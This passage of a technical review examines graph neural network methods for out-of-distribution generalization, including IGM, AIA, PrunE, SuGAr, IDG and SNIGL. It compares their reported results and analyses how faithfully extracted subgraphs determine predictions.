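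The opposite error can occur when class proportions differ between environments, as they do between small and large molecules in NCI1. If size ranges were the environments, any subgraph that determined the class would also help predict the size range, and the first test would exclude it. Gui and colleagues report that LECI significantly outperforms earlier methods on synthetic and real data, so environment labels can help a graph-specific method, but the gain depends on labels that mark changes in the bases themselves.

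### Co-mixup and deliberately mismatched parts

Labeling training graphs by environment does not add structures that are missing from all of them. *Graph Invariant Learning with Subgraph Co-mixup for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives an example in which training graphs have 6 to 8 vertices and test graphs have 30 to 50, so no group of training graphs resembles the test set. The paper's method, IGM, mixes parts of different training graphs in two ways, one to generate environments and the other to regularize the classifier.

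Environment Mixup joins the extracted subgraph of one graph to the remainder of a graph from another class by adding random edges between them. The new graph keeps the label of the extracted subgraph. Each rule for choosing the other class, such as joining house subgraphs to the remainders of crane graphs, produces one environment. IGM then applies the IRM and V-REx penalties to these environments and the original data. Unlike DIR, IGM builds a new graph and passes it through the network.

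Invariant Mixup averages the vectors of two extracted subgraphs with a random weight and averages their labels with the same weight, so a mixture of 70 per cent house and 30 per cent cycle has a label in those proportions. This relies on two assumptions, that the extracted subgraph determines the label whatever surrounds it and that labels should change gradually along a line between two subgraph vectors.

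Choosing the remainder from another class creates a much larger difference between the environments than random swapping does. With b = 0.9, a rule that predicts the class from the base is wrong for 10 per cent of the original graphs. If the split is right, houses in the generated environment are mostly attached to wheels, and the same rule is wrong for 95 per cent of those graphs. V-REx can easily detect this difference in error rates.

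This strength becomes a weakness when the extractor splits a graph wrongly. If it selects the base instead of the motif, a tree from a house graph keeps the label "house" when IGM joins it to a crane. A classifier that uses the motif is then wrong for every generated graph, while one that uses the base is still wrong for only 10 per cent. Random swaps do similar damage. In a two-class example in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, they reduce the motif's agreement with the label from 75 per cent to 50 per cent, which is chance, but leave the base's agreement at 85 per cent.

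IGM evidently avoids this error often enough to do well on the version of Spurious-Motif that Chen and colleagues generated.

| Method | Bias 0.33 | Bias 0.90 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.49 ± 3.50 | 49.64 ± 4.63 | 9.85 |
| CIGA, version 2 | 77.33 ± 9.13 | 63.41 ± 7.38 | 13.92 |
| IGM | 82.36 ± 7.39 | 76.11 ± 8.86 | 6.25 |

Unlike CIGA, IGM loses less accuracy than ERM as the bias rises. But it also gains almost 23 points over ERM when the base is uninformative, so most of its advantage again comes from something other than robustness to the bias. The ERM and CIGA scores are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, which suggests that they were taken from the earlier paper and not from new runs under the same conditions as IGM.

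The gains on real data are smaller. IGM's ROC-AUC exceeded ERM's by 1.5 to 4.8 points on four molecular datasets. On the size split of PROTEINS, the Matthews correlation coefficient rose from 0.22 to 0.43, but CIGA had reached 0.40. Either kind of mixup alone improved on ERM by only 1.6 per cent on average across three datasets, and removing Environment Mixup reduced performance more than removing Invariant Mixup.

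IGM does not solve the size problem that motivates it, because joining parts of two graphs with at most eight vertices each cannot produce a graph with 30 vertices.

### Adversarial augmentation for covariate shift

AIA (adversarial invariant augmentation), a later method by Sui and colleagues, changes the spurious part of a graph instead of replacing it. As Zeng and Gan describe it, two networks each assign a value between 0 and 1 to every vertex and edge. One network marks the part to keep, and the other, the adversary, alters the rest to make the graph harder to classify. AIA combines the two sets of values into an augmented graph with the original label, and trains the networks alternately.

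The method rests on two principles. The adjacency and attributes of the stable part should stay the same, and the augmented graphs should lie outside the training distribution. The second principle uses a measure of covariate shift,

½ ∫ |P_train(G) − P_test(G)| dG,

taken only over graphs that one of the two distributions can produce and the other cannot. The measure is 0 if both distributions cover the same graphs and 1 if they have none in common. AIA aims for a value near 1 between the original and augmented graphs.

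This goal does not determine which new graphs to create. Values between 0 and 1 can weaken a bond or hide an atom, but they cannot add a vertex, a longer chain or a new ring. The augmented graphs may therefore differ from the training graphs without resembling the test graphs more closely. The adversary may also destroy any part of the motif that the first network fails to mark.

Zeng and Gan found that AIA's vectors for the stable and altered parts overlapped, so their version, MPAIACL, adds contrastive losses to separate them. One loss pulls the stable part's vector towards the augmented graph's and away from the altered part's. A second pushes the altered part's vector away from the original graph's. MPAIACL makes the same kind of augmented graph as AIA, and the augmentation is still meant to leave the label and the stable part unchanged.

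The table gives their results under covariate shift, as ROC-AUC for HIV and accuracy for the rest, in per cent.

| Shift | ERM | GALA | AIA | MPAIACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs on new bases | 68.66 | 55.03 | 68.93 | 69.77 |
| Motifs in larger graphs | 51.74 | 54.78 | 55.85 | 63.71 |
| HIV, new scaffolds | 69.58 | 67.37 | 71.15 | 69.69 |
| HIV, smaller molecules | 59.94 | 58.76 | 56.30 | 60.39 |
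| Digits in new colors | 28.60 | 53.30 | 36.37 | 42.35 |

MPAIACL gains 12 points on larger motif graphs, more than twice the standard deviation of 5.02. On smaller HIV molecules it gains 0.45, which is negligible beside a standard deviation of 4.01. AIA scores below ERM on that split, although hiding atoms might be expected to help with smaller molecules. GALA succeeds with spurious correlations but loses almost 14 points on new bases, so that success carries over poorly to unfamiliar structures.

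Zeng and Gan also tested six other molecular datasets, each split by size and by scaffold. On average over these 12 splits, AIA beat ERM by only 0.1 ROC-AUC points, MPAIACL by 2.2, and GREA, which only recombines parts of the training graphs, by 2.0. These results give little reason to think that generating new structures helps more than recombining existing ones, at least when knowledge of the test molecules doesn't guide the generation.

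The source of MPAIACL's improvement over AIA is also unclear. On BBBP, the method performed worse than AIA without the contrastive loss for the stable part, but on the size split its performance generally fell as the weight of that loss rose from 0.1 to 1. The reported gain over AIA in the ablation that removed this loss was 4.01 per cent, about twice the gain in the main results for either split. Zeng and Gan acknowledge that their approach rests more on experiment than on theory, that the altered parts may not reflect real conditions, and that contrastive learning can widen this discrepancy.

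## Removing spurious structure and combining several subgraphs

The extractors described so far search for one subgraph that determines the label and can select the base by mistake. Some newer methods instead learn the spurious part first or delete it edge by edge. Others keep several candidate subgraphs or change the criterion for choosing one.

### Learning the spurious part first

EQuAD (2024) and LIRS (2025) begin with self-supervised learning, which trains a network on graphs without their labels. According to *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), EQuAD then learns invariant features by unlearning the spurious ones from the first stage, and LIRS removes the spurious features from those that a network has learnt by ERM.

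The first stage follows the Infomax principle, which maximizes the mutual information I(h; G) between a representation h and the graph G, regardless of the label. In Spurious-Motif, h probably describes mainly the base, because the base contains most of the edges in an average training graph.

In a simplified linear example, let c be 1 or −1 depending on the motif, and let s be 1 or −1 depending on the base. Suppose c and s agree in 90 per cent of the training graphs. If ERM learns the feature c + s, the best linear prediction of that feature from s is 1.8s. Subtracting this prediction leaves c − 0.8s, which always has the same sign as c, so a classifier can identify the motif from that sign even when the test bases are random.

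The removal fails if the self-supervised stage also learns c + s, because subtraction then leaves nothing. This could easily happen when the cause makes up most of the graph. The removal also fails if ERM has learnt only s, because the cause is then missing from the features LIRS starts with.

Qiu and colleagues report scores for both methods on 13 splits, with three runs each. The table shows the splits with the largest and smallest gains over ERM. The IC50 data record how strongly compounds bind to drug targets.

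| Method | Digits in new colors | Tweets of different length | IC50, size split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.82 ± 3.24 | 57.04 ± 1.70 | 67.50 ± 0.38 |
| EQuAD | 48.98 ± 2.36 | 57.47 ± 1.43 | 68.19 ± 0.24 |
| LIRS | 49.87 ± 2.62 | 58.29 ± 1.03 | 68.32 ± 0.33 |

Both methods gain most on the digits, by 21 and 22 points. Color is an attribute of the vertices throughout the image, so a self-supervised network is very likely to pick it up. EQuAD gains least on the tweets (0.43 points, well within the spread), and LIRS gains least on the IC50 size split (0.82 points).

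### Pruning edges with PrunE

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that uninformative edges are easier to find than causal ones. A few spurious edges may be strongly associated with the label, but most are only weakly associated with it. A direct search for causal edges can give some of the motif's edges low scores and break the motif up. Their method, PrunE, is designed to keep the motif whole, even though a few spurious edges will survive.

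Its extractor gives each edge a probability p of staying, and the training loss is

cross-entropy + λ₁ (share of edges kept − η)² + λ₂ · average of |p − ε| over the lowest-ranked K per cent of edges.

The first penalty sets a budget, with η usually 0.5, 0.75 or 0.85. The second pushes the weakest edges towards ε, which is 1 divided by the number of edges. Its weight λ₂ is only 0.01 or 0.001, so that the cross-entropy can outweigh it for any edge that helps the prediction.

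PrunE's theory, like GIL's, assumes FIIF. In the PIIF example with noisy labels, the base predicts the label better than the motif does, so the motif's edges contribute least to the prediction and PrunE is most likely to remove them. Even under FIIF, the argument assumes that ERM uses everything that correlates with the label. If the roof alone identifies a house motif, the walls add nothing to the prediction and the penalties can remove them.

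The theorems do not close these gaps. One concludes that the optimal extractor keeps only the invariant subgraph, but with η = 0.5 the budget for an average Spurious-Motif graph is about 18 edges, 12 more than the house motif has. Another bounds the difference between training and test loss by a quantity that grows with the size of the spurious subgraph, but that loss concerns whether an edge is present, not the graph's label. This bound also shrinks to zero as the training and test sets grow, however different their graphs are, so it cannot hold for arbitrary shifts.

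The experimental evidence is more favorable. On motif graphs with new bases, Yao and colleagues counted how many of PrunE's highest-ranked edges belonged to the motif. Shortening the list from five times the motif's size to 1.5 times removed many base edges but hardly any motif edges. PrunE also kept more of the motif than GSAT, CIGA or AIA. Deleting edges does not help in itself, since DropEdge, which deletes them at random during training, scored 45.08 ± 4.46 on this split, against 68.66 ± 4.25 for ERM. Yao and colleagues report that PrunE beats the second-best method by up to 24.19 per cent.

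### Keeping several subgraphs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, give aspirin as an example of a molecule whose activity has more than one cause. They attribute its activity to both its carboxyl group and its ester group, and argue that a method that finds only one of them will also pick up spurious structure. Their method, SuGAr, trains ten networks in parallel from the same initial weights, using CIGA's objective.

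Two devices make the networks differ. Each trains on graphs from which a sampler has randomly dropped 5 to 15 per cent of the structure, and a penalty discourages any two extractors from choosing the same edges. If gᵢ(G) is the list of edge scores from extractor i, the objective is to minimize

Σᵢ (Rᵢ + α · contrastive lossᵢ) + β Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢ(G) · gⱼ(G),

where Rᵢ is the classification loss of network i. If two extractors both give the six edges of a house a score of 1 and all other edges 0, the product is 6. If one selects a house and the other a separate cycle, it is 0. But it is also 0 if the second selects the tree, so the penalty encourages different subgraphs without favoring causal ones.

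To exclude networks that have learnt the base, Liu and colleagues rank the networks by validation accuracy and add each one only if it does not lower the combination's accuracy. This works on the synthetic data because the validation graphs, as in CIGA's tests, have no spurious pairing. It would not exclude such networks if the validation graphs had the same bias as the training graphs.

The ensemble version of SuGAr then averages the edge scores of the selected networks and keeps the k edges with the highest averages. Every classifier makes a prediction from this merged subgraph, and SuGAr averages their class probabilities. Averaging the edge scores can remove a group of edges that only a few networks find. If two of ten networks give an edge a score of 1 and the others give it 0, its average is 0.2, so it ranks below an edge that gets 0.3 from all ten. Liu and colleagues also propose using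 the highest score instead of the average, which would keep the group but also edges that a single network scores highly by mistake. Another version reduces computation by averaging the networks' weights, so that only one network has to run at test time.

*PISA* (Ghasemi, Wani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the equal weighting with a learnt one. It trains the networks in the same way, freezes them, and then trains an MLP by cross-entropy to combine their class scores into one prediction. The MLP can weight the networks differently for different graphs, but its input is only their scores, not the subgraphs behind them. If the training data contain a misleading base, as in the PIIF example, the MLP will learn to give more weight to a network that relies on the base than to one that relies on the motif.

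### What several subgraphs add

Liu and colleagues built the SUMotif dataset, in which each graph contains two of the three motifs and the label is the pair. Knowing one motif still leaves two possible classes, so a classifier that recognizes only one of a graph's motifs can be right just half the time. The table compares results on SUMotif and on Liu and colleagues' version of Spurious-Motif. The results come from five runs per method, except PISA's, which Ghasemi and colleagues report.

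| Method | One motif, bias 0.33 | One motif, bias 0.90 | Two motifs, bias 0.33 | Two motifs, bias 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.26 ± 5.19 | 36.89 ± 0.89 | 57.72 ± 8.40 | 40.34 ± 4.26 |
| CIGA | 63.70 ± 8.47 | 53.20 ± 19.19 | 64.17 ± 12.10 | 48.28 ± 14.24 |
| Plain ensemble of CIGA networks | 60.23 ± 8.49 | 61.25 ± 9.37 | 76.85 ± 1.38 | 54.84 ± 15.89 |
| SuGAr, ensemble | 82.82 ± 8.90 | 84.80 ± 3.67 | 90.18 ± 3.57 | 77.71 ± 5.16 |
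| PISA | 88.72 ± 8.10 | 84.02 ± 7.95 | 80.77 ± 8.60 | 78.15 ± 6.20 |

SuGAr clearly improves on a plain ensemble, but covering several causes is not the main reason. Averaged over three levels of bias, it leads by 18.8 points on the two-motif graphs and by 23.4 points on the one-motif graphs, which have only one cause to find. CIGA's extractor also scores edges one by one, so a single subgraph can contain two separate groups of edges if k is large enough. Training several networks may help find these groups, but it is not needed to represent them.

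The results on molecules are harder to interpret. On six drug-binding splits, SuGAr's ensemble gains an average of 4.3 points over ERM, while the plain ensemble gains 3.3. Nobody separated the molecules with several active groups from those with one, so the one-point difference could have other causes.

SuGAr's gains over ERM range from 1.35 points on the scaffold split of EC50, another drug-binding dataset (65.56 ± 0.43 against 64.21 ± 0.89), to 47.9 points on one-motif graphs at bias 0.90. On colored digits it gains 18.4 points, but with a standard deviation of 17.6, so the method probably succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

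PISA's largest gain over ERM is 47.1 points, also on one-motif graphs at bias 0.90, using the ERM score reported by Liu and colleagues. On SST5, a set of sentiment-labeled sentences, it scores slightly below ERM (43.80 ± 1.25 against 44.21 ± 0.91). Ghasemi and colleagues report a consistent lead over SuGAr, but nearly all the SuGAr scores in their tables are for the weight-averaged version, which needs less compute than the ensemble version. The ensemble averages 84.5 on the six synthetic datasets, compared with 83.4 for PISA, and both average 65.4 on the nine real ones. PISA's learnt weighting therefore has no measurable advantage over equal weights.

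### Choosing the subgraph that varies least

Qiu and colleagues propose a different test for the cause, the Invariant Distribution Criterion, which does not need IRM. Let Δ(Z) be the distance between the distributions of a subgraph Z in two environments. They state in Theorem 1 that Δ(G_c) < Δ(G′), where G_c is the invariant subgraph and G′ is any other subgraph. In the motif data, for instance, the same three motifs recur in every environment while the bases change.

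A substructure that is common in every environment but irrelevant to the label is a counterexample. Suppose every graph contains the same small star, plus either a house or a crane that determines the label. Graphs with houses make up 50 per cent of one environment and 30 per cent of the other, and the base changes from wheels to ladders. Δ in the table is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

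| Selected part | Δ | Determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0.2 | Yes |
| Base | 1 | No |
| Star | 0 | No |
| Motif and star | 0.2 | Yes |

The criterion selects the star. The proof overlooks this case because it assumes that all non-causal parts vary between environments.

The theorem has a similar problem with parts of the causal subgraph. Discarding information never increases total variation, so the roof of a house varies no more than the whole house, and an empty subgraph does not vary at all. The proof for this case compares the joint distributions of subgraph and label, but the same rule applies to them.

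Qiu and colleagues' method, IDG, also requires the subgraph to predict the label, which rules out the star alone. The motif and star together can still be selected, because they predict the label as well as the motif alone does and vary no more. Including the star is harmless if every test graph contains it, but a classifier trained with the star may fail on graphs without it.

IDG does not measure Δ directly. It uses the norm (length) of the vector H_Z that the predictor computes from the subgraph. When Qiu and colleagues replaced a growing share of a graph's edges at random, both the norm and the accuracy fell. They explain this by the weight matrices of trained networks, which amplify a few directions and nearly erase the rest, so unfamiliar inputs produce weaker responses. The extractor therefore minimizes

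cross-entropy − λ₁ log‖H_Z‖ + λ₂ · entropy of the edge scores,

with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.01. The entropy term pushes each score towards 0 or 1. The predictor minimizes cross-entropy alone, and the two take turns. IDG needs no environment labels, though the training data must come from several environments.

The norm is a doubtful substitute for Δ because it reflects how familiar a structure is, and a base that occurs in many training graphs is also familiar. The norm can also depend on the structure's shape. IDG uses GIN, which sums over neighbours, so the sum can be much larger at the hub of a large wheel than anywhere in a house, where each vertex has at most three neighbours.

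IDG's largest gain over ERM is on colored digits, from 27.82 ± 3.24 to 55.32 ± 3.67, and its smallest is on the IC50 scaffold split, from 68.79 ± 0.47 to 69.97 ± 0.31. Without the norm term, IDG scored 49.64 on the digits and 76.64 on the EC50 assay split, where the full method scored 80.54 and ERM scored 67.39. The term helps, but the rest of the method accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the gain on these two datasets.

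### Necessity, sufficiency and the variant part

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying invariant and variant features for graph out-of-distribution*, look for a pattern that is both necessary and sufficient for the label. Their method, SNIGL, uses the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a measure from causal inference. It is the probability that a graph would have label y if it had the pattern c and would not have label y otherwise. Nobody can observe the same graph both with and without the pattern, so SNIGL maximizes a lower bound:

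PNS ≥ [P(y | c) − P(y)] / (1 − P(c)).

The bound assumes that the pattern and the label have no common cause. It simplifies to P(y | c) − P(y | not c). In the example below, half the graphs are houses and some of the others are grids made of squares.

| Pattern | Houses with it | Other graphs with it | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (necessary only) | 100% | 40% | 0.71 |
| House with a chimney (sufficient only) | 40% | 0% | 0.63 |
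| Roof (both) | 100% | 0% | 1 |

This measure handles the irrelevant star better than the Invariant Distribution Criterion does, because the bound is about 0 if nearly every graph has the star whatever its label. But the measure can't be used to identify spurious associations. For example, in Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, the tree base has a bound of 0.85 for the house label. SNIGL therefore assumes that another method has already found the invariant part, and in practice adds CIGA's objective. For each training environment, the loss is the sum of the negated PNS bound, CIGA's loss and the loss of a joint prediction from the invariant and variant parts. A penalty with weight 0.001 encourages the two parts to be independent given the label.

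SNIGL keeps the variant part because some labels have no pattern that is both necessary and sufficient. On the test graphs, the invariant classifier first assigns provisional labels. A new classifier learns to predict these from the variant part S, and SNIGL corrects its output for the errors in the provisional labels. For two classes, Bayes' rule then combines the predictions as

logit P(Y | C, S) = logit P(Y | C) + logit P(Y | S) − logit P(Y),

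where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). (The printed formula adds the last term, which does not affect ROC-AUC because the term is the same for every graph.) If the two parts give probabilities of 75 and 90 per cent and the classes are equally common, the combined probability is 96 per cent. This is valid only if C and S are independent given the label, as under PIIF. Under FIIF they are not, so the formula counts some of the evidence twice.

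The printed correction for wrong provisional labels is flawed because the algorithm sets each label to the most probable class, whereas the theorem assumes they are drawn at random using the invariant classifier's probabilities. Suppose those probabilities are always 75 or 25 per cent, the classes are balanced, and S indicates the true class 90 per cent of the time. The algorithm's correction then turns the new classifier's 70 per cent into an impossible probability of 130 per cent.

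Across the synthetic and HIV tests, with four runs each, SNIGL's smallest gain over ERM was on HIV molecules with new scaffolds, from 69.55 ± 2.39 to 72.78 ± 0.72. The largest was on the mixed version of Spurious-Motif at bias 0.90, from 49.64 ± 4.63 to 78.22 ± 9.18. In CIGA's tests, however, ERM had that same score on the version without misleading attributes and only 41.36 on the mixed version, so the comparison may combine results from two datasets. SNIGL also has the advantage of adapting to the unlabeled test graphs, which ERM does not do.

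## Whether the extracted subgraph determines the prediction

The guarantees for subgraph methods assume that the extractor finds the invariant subgraph and that the classifier uses nothing else. High accuracy does not establish either assumption, because a network can predict the right label even when one of them fails. Researchers can check the first assumption directly on synthetic data, since the designers of the data know which edges form the motif.

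### How much of the motif extractors find

Wu and colleagues checked DIR's extractor on Spurious-Motif with Precision@5, the share of the five highest-scoring edges that belong to the motif.

| Method | Balanced data | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.183 | 0.134 |
| Top-k pooling | 0.215 | 0.148 |
| DIR | 0.257 | 0.192 |

DIR has the highest score in both columns, but 0.257 means that only 1.3 of the top five edges belong to the motif on average, and 0.192 means about one. The score expected by chance depends on graph size, because the six edges of a house make up 17 per cent of an average training graph and 5 per cent of an average test graph. DIR's score at b = 0.9 is therefore close to chance for graphs of training size and about four times chance for graphs of test size.

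The extracted subgraph can contain the motif even when the score is low, because DIR passes a quarter of all edges to the classifier, not just the five top-ranked ones. But if four of those five come from the base, the scores don't justify calling the subgraph the cause of the label.

Later extractors do better. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) compares GSAT with GMT-sam, a subgraph-sampling method that it introduces. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random motif edge ranks above a random base edge, and all figures are in per cent.

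| Network and method | Precision@5, b = 0.5 | Precision@5, b = 0.9 | ROC-AUC, b = 0.5 | ROC-AUC, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN with GSAT | 46.7 | 35.3 | 74.5 | 65.3 |
| GIN with GMT-sam | 56.6 | 40.4 | 85.5 | 73.5 |
| PNA with GSAT | 56.1 | 51.8 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| PNA with GMT-sam | 63.0 | 63.5 | 88.3 | 85.3 |

(A second table in the paper gives 72.95 instead of 65.3 for GIN with GSAT, probably a copying error, since 72.95 is also the value for b = 0.7.) In the same comparison, DIR's ROC-AUC was 78.2 at b = 0.5 and 49.1 at b = 0.9, which is chance level. Even the best extractor puts only about three motif edges in its top five. A ROC-AUC of 85.3 is also weaker than it sounds, because in a graph with 125 base edges, it would rank the average motif edge below about 18 of them.

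Recovery was also poor on Motif2, a dataset from the LECI paper. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) reports an overlap of only about 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match, between the true motif and the subgraphs that CIGA and GSAT extract.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 82.5 for GSAT on graphs made from handwritten digits. SMGNN, which also extracts a subgraph before classifying, scored 43.2 ± 18.5, no better than chance, yet classified 86.8 per cent of the digits correctly. Its classifier must have received information about the digit in some other way.

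### Three leaks past the mask

In GREA and some versions of CIGA, the classifier receives vertex vectors that a GNN computed on the whole graph. Suppose every vertex starts with the value 1, and each round replaces its value with the sum of its neighbours' values. An edge joins a bottom corner of a house to either a leaf of a tree or a rim vertex of a wheel. After one round, the leaf has the value 2 and the rim vertex has 4. After the second, the corner has the value 7 on the tree and 9 on the wheel. If the mask then removes the base, the corner keeps its value, so the classifier still receives information about the base.

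A soft mask gives base edges a low weight instead of removing them, so they can still affect the prediction. An average test graph in Spurious-Motif has about 125 edges outside the motif. At 0.05 each, their weights add up to 6.25, slightly more than the total for the six edges of a house at full weight. Later layers can also amplify small values. Even a weight of exactly zero does not remove the base's influence if the readout averages over all vertices. The five vertices of the house make up 20 per cent of an average training graph but 6 per cent of an average test graph, so the same house produces different graph vectors.

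The shape or size of the mask can also carry information. Suppose the extractor keeps the whole house when the base is a tree, but drops one wall when the base is a wheel. Every selected edge belongs to the motif, so Precision@5 is 1. The classifier receives no part of the base, but it can still infer the base from the missing wall. Similarly, if the extractor keeps a fixed share of edges, as DIR does, the size of the subgraph reveals the size of the graph.

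### Faithfulness and its link to invariance

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues call an extracted subgraph strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the model's output. It is strictly necessary if every change to the subgraph changes the output, and strictly faithful if it is both. The extractor runs again on each altered graph, so the test covers both the extractor's stability and whether information from the rest of the graph leaks into the classifier.

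In practice, sufficiency and necessity are measured by degree. Let s be the average change in the predicted class probabilities when the rest of the graph is altered, for example by replacing it with the rest of another graph. Let n be the average change when edges are deleted from the subgraph. Sufficiency is exp(−s), necessity is 1 − exp(−n), and faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two. With s = 0.2 and n = 0.5, sufficiency is 0.82, necessity is 0.39 and faithfulness is 0.53. Necessity matters because a method that extracts the whole graph achieves perfect sufficiency without identifying which part determines the prediction.

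Without strict sufficiency, a classifier may not be invariant even if its extractor finds exactly the invariant subgraph. Some change to the rest of the graph will alter the prediction, and the rest is the part that varies between environments. Strict sufficiency is still a stronger requirement than invariance, because it covers every possible change to the rest of the graph. For example, a classifier that fails only on star-shaped bases is invariant across environments that contain no stars.

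A theorem in the same paper bounds how much the average probability a model gives the true label can differ between ID and OOD graphs. The bound is the sum of errors in the extracted structure, errors in its vertex features, and lack of sufficiency. A small difference does not imply good predictions, since a classifier that guesses at random has a difference of zero.

Experiments with LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three motif datasets agree with the theorem. Across the nine combinations of method and dataset, the gap between ID and OOD performance had a correlation of −0.83 with a combined score for faithfulness and recovery of the invariant part. Nine is a small sample, and the combined score does not isolate the contribution of faithfulness.

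The choice of metric also affects the ranking of methods. On Motif2, CIGA had the lowest sufficiency of the three on ID graphs (65 per cent) and the highest on OOD graphs (85 per cent). Its accuracy on the OOD graphs was 46 per cent, so its predictions were fairly stable but often wrong. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already identified limitations in both the networks and the metrics. According to Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, it found that the classifiers seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to the ones their own extractors selected.

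### Four remedies

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues tested four changes to existing methods:

- The classifier receives the raw vertex attributes instead of the extractor's vectors.
- The extractor gives the rest of the graph a score of exactly zero.
- The readout covers only the extracted subgraph or, with soft masks, weights each vertex by the scores of its edges.
- The network has no virtual vertex, which would connect the subgraph to everything else.

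The table compares the original methods with versions that add every remedy they lack. All figures are percentages on OOD graphs, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Motif2, accuracy | Motif2, faithfulness | Colored digits, accuracy | Colored digits, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85 | 58 | 26 | 48 |
| LECI with remedies | 79 | 55 | 75 | 61 |
| CIGA | 46 | 38 | 23 | 36 |
| CIGA with remedies | 47 | 39 | 23 | 50 |
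| GSAT | 75 | 58 | 25 | 48 |
| GSAT with remedies | 64 | 47 | 17 | 51 |

LECI's accuracy on the colored digits nearly triples, and restricting only the readout raises it to 58 per cent. Its extractor had evidently found useful structure in the digit graphs that the classifier was not relying on. No other method gains this much, and GSAT loses accuracy on both datasets.

Restricting the readout was the most dependable change, raising faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons and leaving it the same in four. But with GSAT on Motif2, it raised faithfulness only from 58 to 60 per cent, while accuracy fell from 75 to 59 per cent. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues explain that accuracy should fall when a classifier has to rely on a poorly chosen subgraph. If so, some of GSAT's original accuracy depended on information outside the subgraph it extracted.

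Scores of exactly zero had inconsistent effects. On the OOD graphs of Motif2, they raised GSAT's accuracy from 75 to 86 per cent but lowered its faithfulness from 58 to 42. In a separate set of runs on Motif2, they reduced GSAT's accuracy from 92 to 53 per cent, probably because gradient-based training works poorly with exact zeros.

None of the four remedies prevents the extractor from choosing a different part of the house for each base. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with no leaks can still change its prediction if changing the base alters the extracted subgraph.

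### Why a weighted graph is a poor average

Chen, Bian and colleagues identify a different problem with soft masks. If the score α of an edge is the probability of keeping it, the mask describes a whole distribution of subgraphs. The predictor they aim for averages the classifier's output f over that distribution:

F(α; G) = Σ f(G′) · Π αₑ · Π (1 − αₑ),

where the sum runs over all subgraphs G′, the first product over the edges in G′ and the second over the edges left out. A graph with 35 edges has about 34 billion such subgraphs, so methods like GSAT run the classifier once, on a single graph whose edges have the weights αₑ. This gives the same result only if f is linear in the weights, and two rounds of message passing are enough to break linearity.

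For example, let f count the two-step walks in a house, which two rounds of summing and a sum readout compute if every vertex starts at 1. Of the 30 such walks, 12 go along an edge and back, and 18 use two different edges. If each edge is kept with probability 0.5, each of the 12 survives half the time and each of the 18 a quarter of the time, so the average count is 10.5. In the weighted graph, each walk counts for the product of its two edge weights, which is 0.25, so the total is 7.5.

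This mismatch need not reduce accuracy, because a classifier trained on weighted graphs can adapt to them. But it undermines interpreting α as the probability that an edge belongs to the subgraph that determines the prediction. The extractor also learns its scores from the gradients of the wrong average.

The paper proposes two solutions. GMT-lin uses the weights in only one round of message passing, which restores linearity in the simplified case. But the other rounds use the unmasked graph, so information from the base can enter the house as in the first leak. During training, GMT-sam draws several subgraphs, classifies each one and averages the predictions. It then freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier on the extracted subgraphs.

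The new classifier accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9 with GIN, GMT-sam scored 46.77 per cent without the new classifier and 55.83 with it. GSAT scored 45.39, and 47.76 with a new classifier. With PNA, the new classifier raised GMT-sam from 52.98 to 67.90 per cent, compared with 61.40 for plain PNA. Sampling therefore seems to improve the extractor, but this improves the predictions only when a new classifier is trained on the finished subgraphs. That classifier no longer averages over many samples, so the final model does not compute F either.

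Chen, Bian and colleagues also measured how much predictions change when random edge scores replace the learnt ones. On two datasets, GSAT's predictions changed a third to a half as much as those of a simulated sampling predictor, so they depended less on the mask. But random scores alter both motif and base edges, so a large change does not show that the prediction depends on the motif alone.

### When the selection encodes the label

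Azzolin, Teso and colleagues give an extreme example of the third leak. In their synthetic dataset, each graph has red and blue vertices, and the label is whether blue vertices outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet vertex, which reveal nothing about the label. An extractor can count the red and blue vertices, then select the violet vertex if blue is in the majority and the green one otherwise. The classifier can then predict the label from the selected vertex's color. Such a model is always right, even though the subgraph it extracts is irrelevant to the task.

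They prove that such a solution can achieve the lowest possible risk under GSAT, CAL, GMT-lin and two other methods. The proof assumes that the graph determines the label, that the extractor gives each vertex one of two scores, and that every graph contains one such uninformative vertex for each class. The theorem does not show that training finds these solutions.

DIR is outside the theorem because it keeps a fixed share of the graph. With ordinary training, it still classified 98.0 per cent of the colored graphs correctly when that share was cut from 50 to 1 per cent, even though it selected green and violet vertices. On sentences labeled by sentiment, DIR reached 82.5 per cent accuracy with a share of 10 per cent, and its subgraphs highlighted punctuation and common function words. These shares are much smaller than DIR's usual settings, so the results do not imply that DIR normally behaves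 this way.

The paper proposes the extension sufficiency test (EST) to detect the problem. EST keeps the extracted subgraph, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and rejects the subgraph if any addition changes the prediction. It rejected 70 per cent of DIR's subgraphs on the colored graphs and 99.5 per cent of SMGNN's on the digits, but only 2.4 per cent of GSAT's on the digits.

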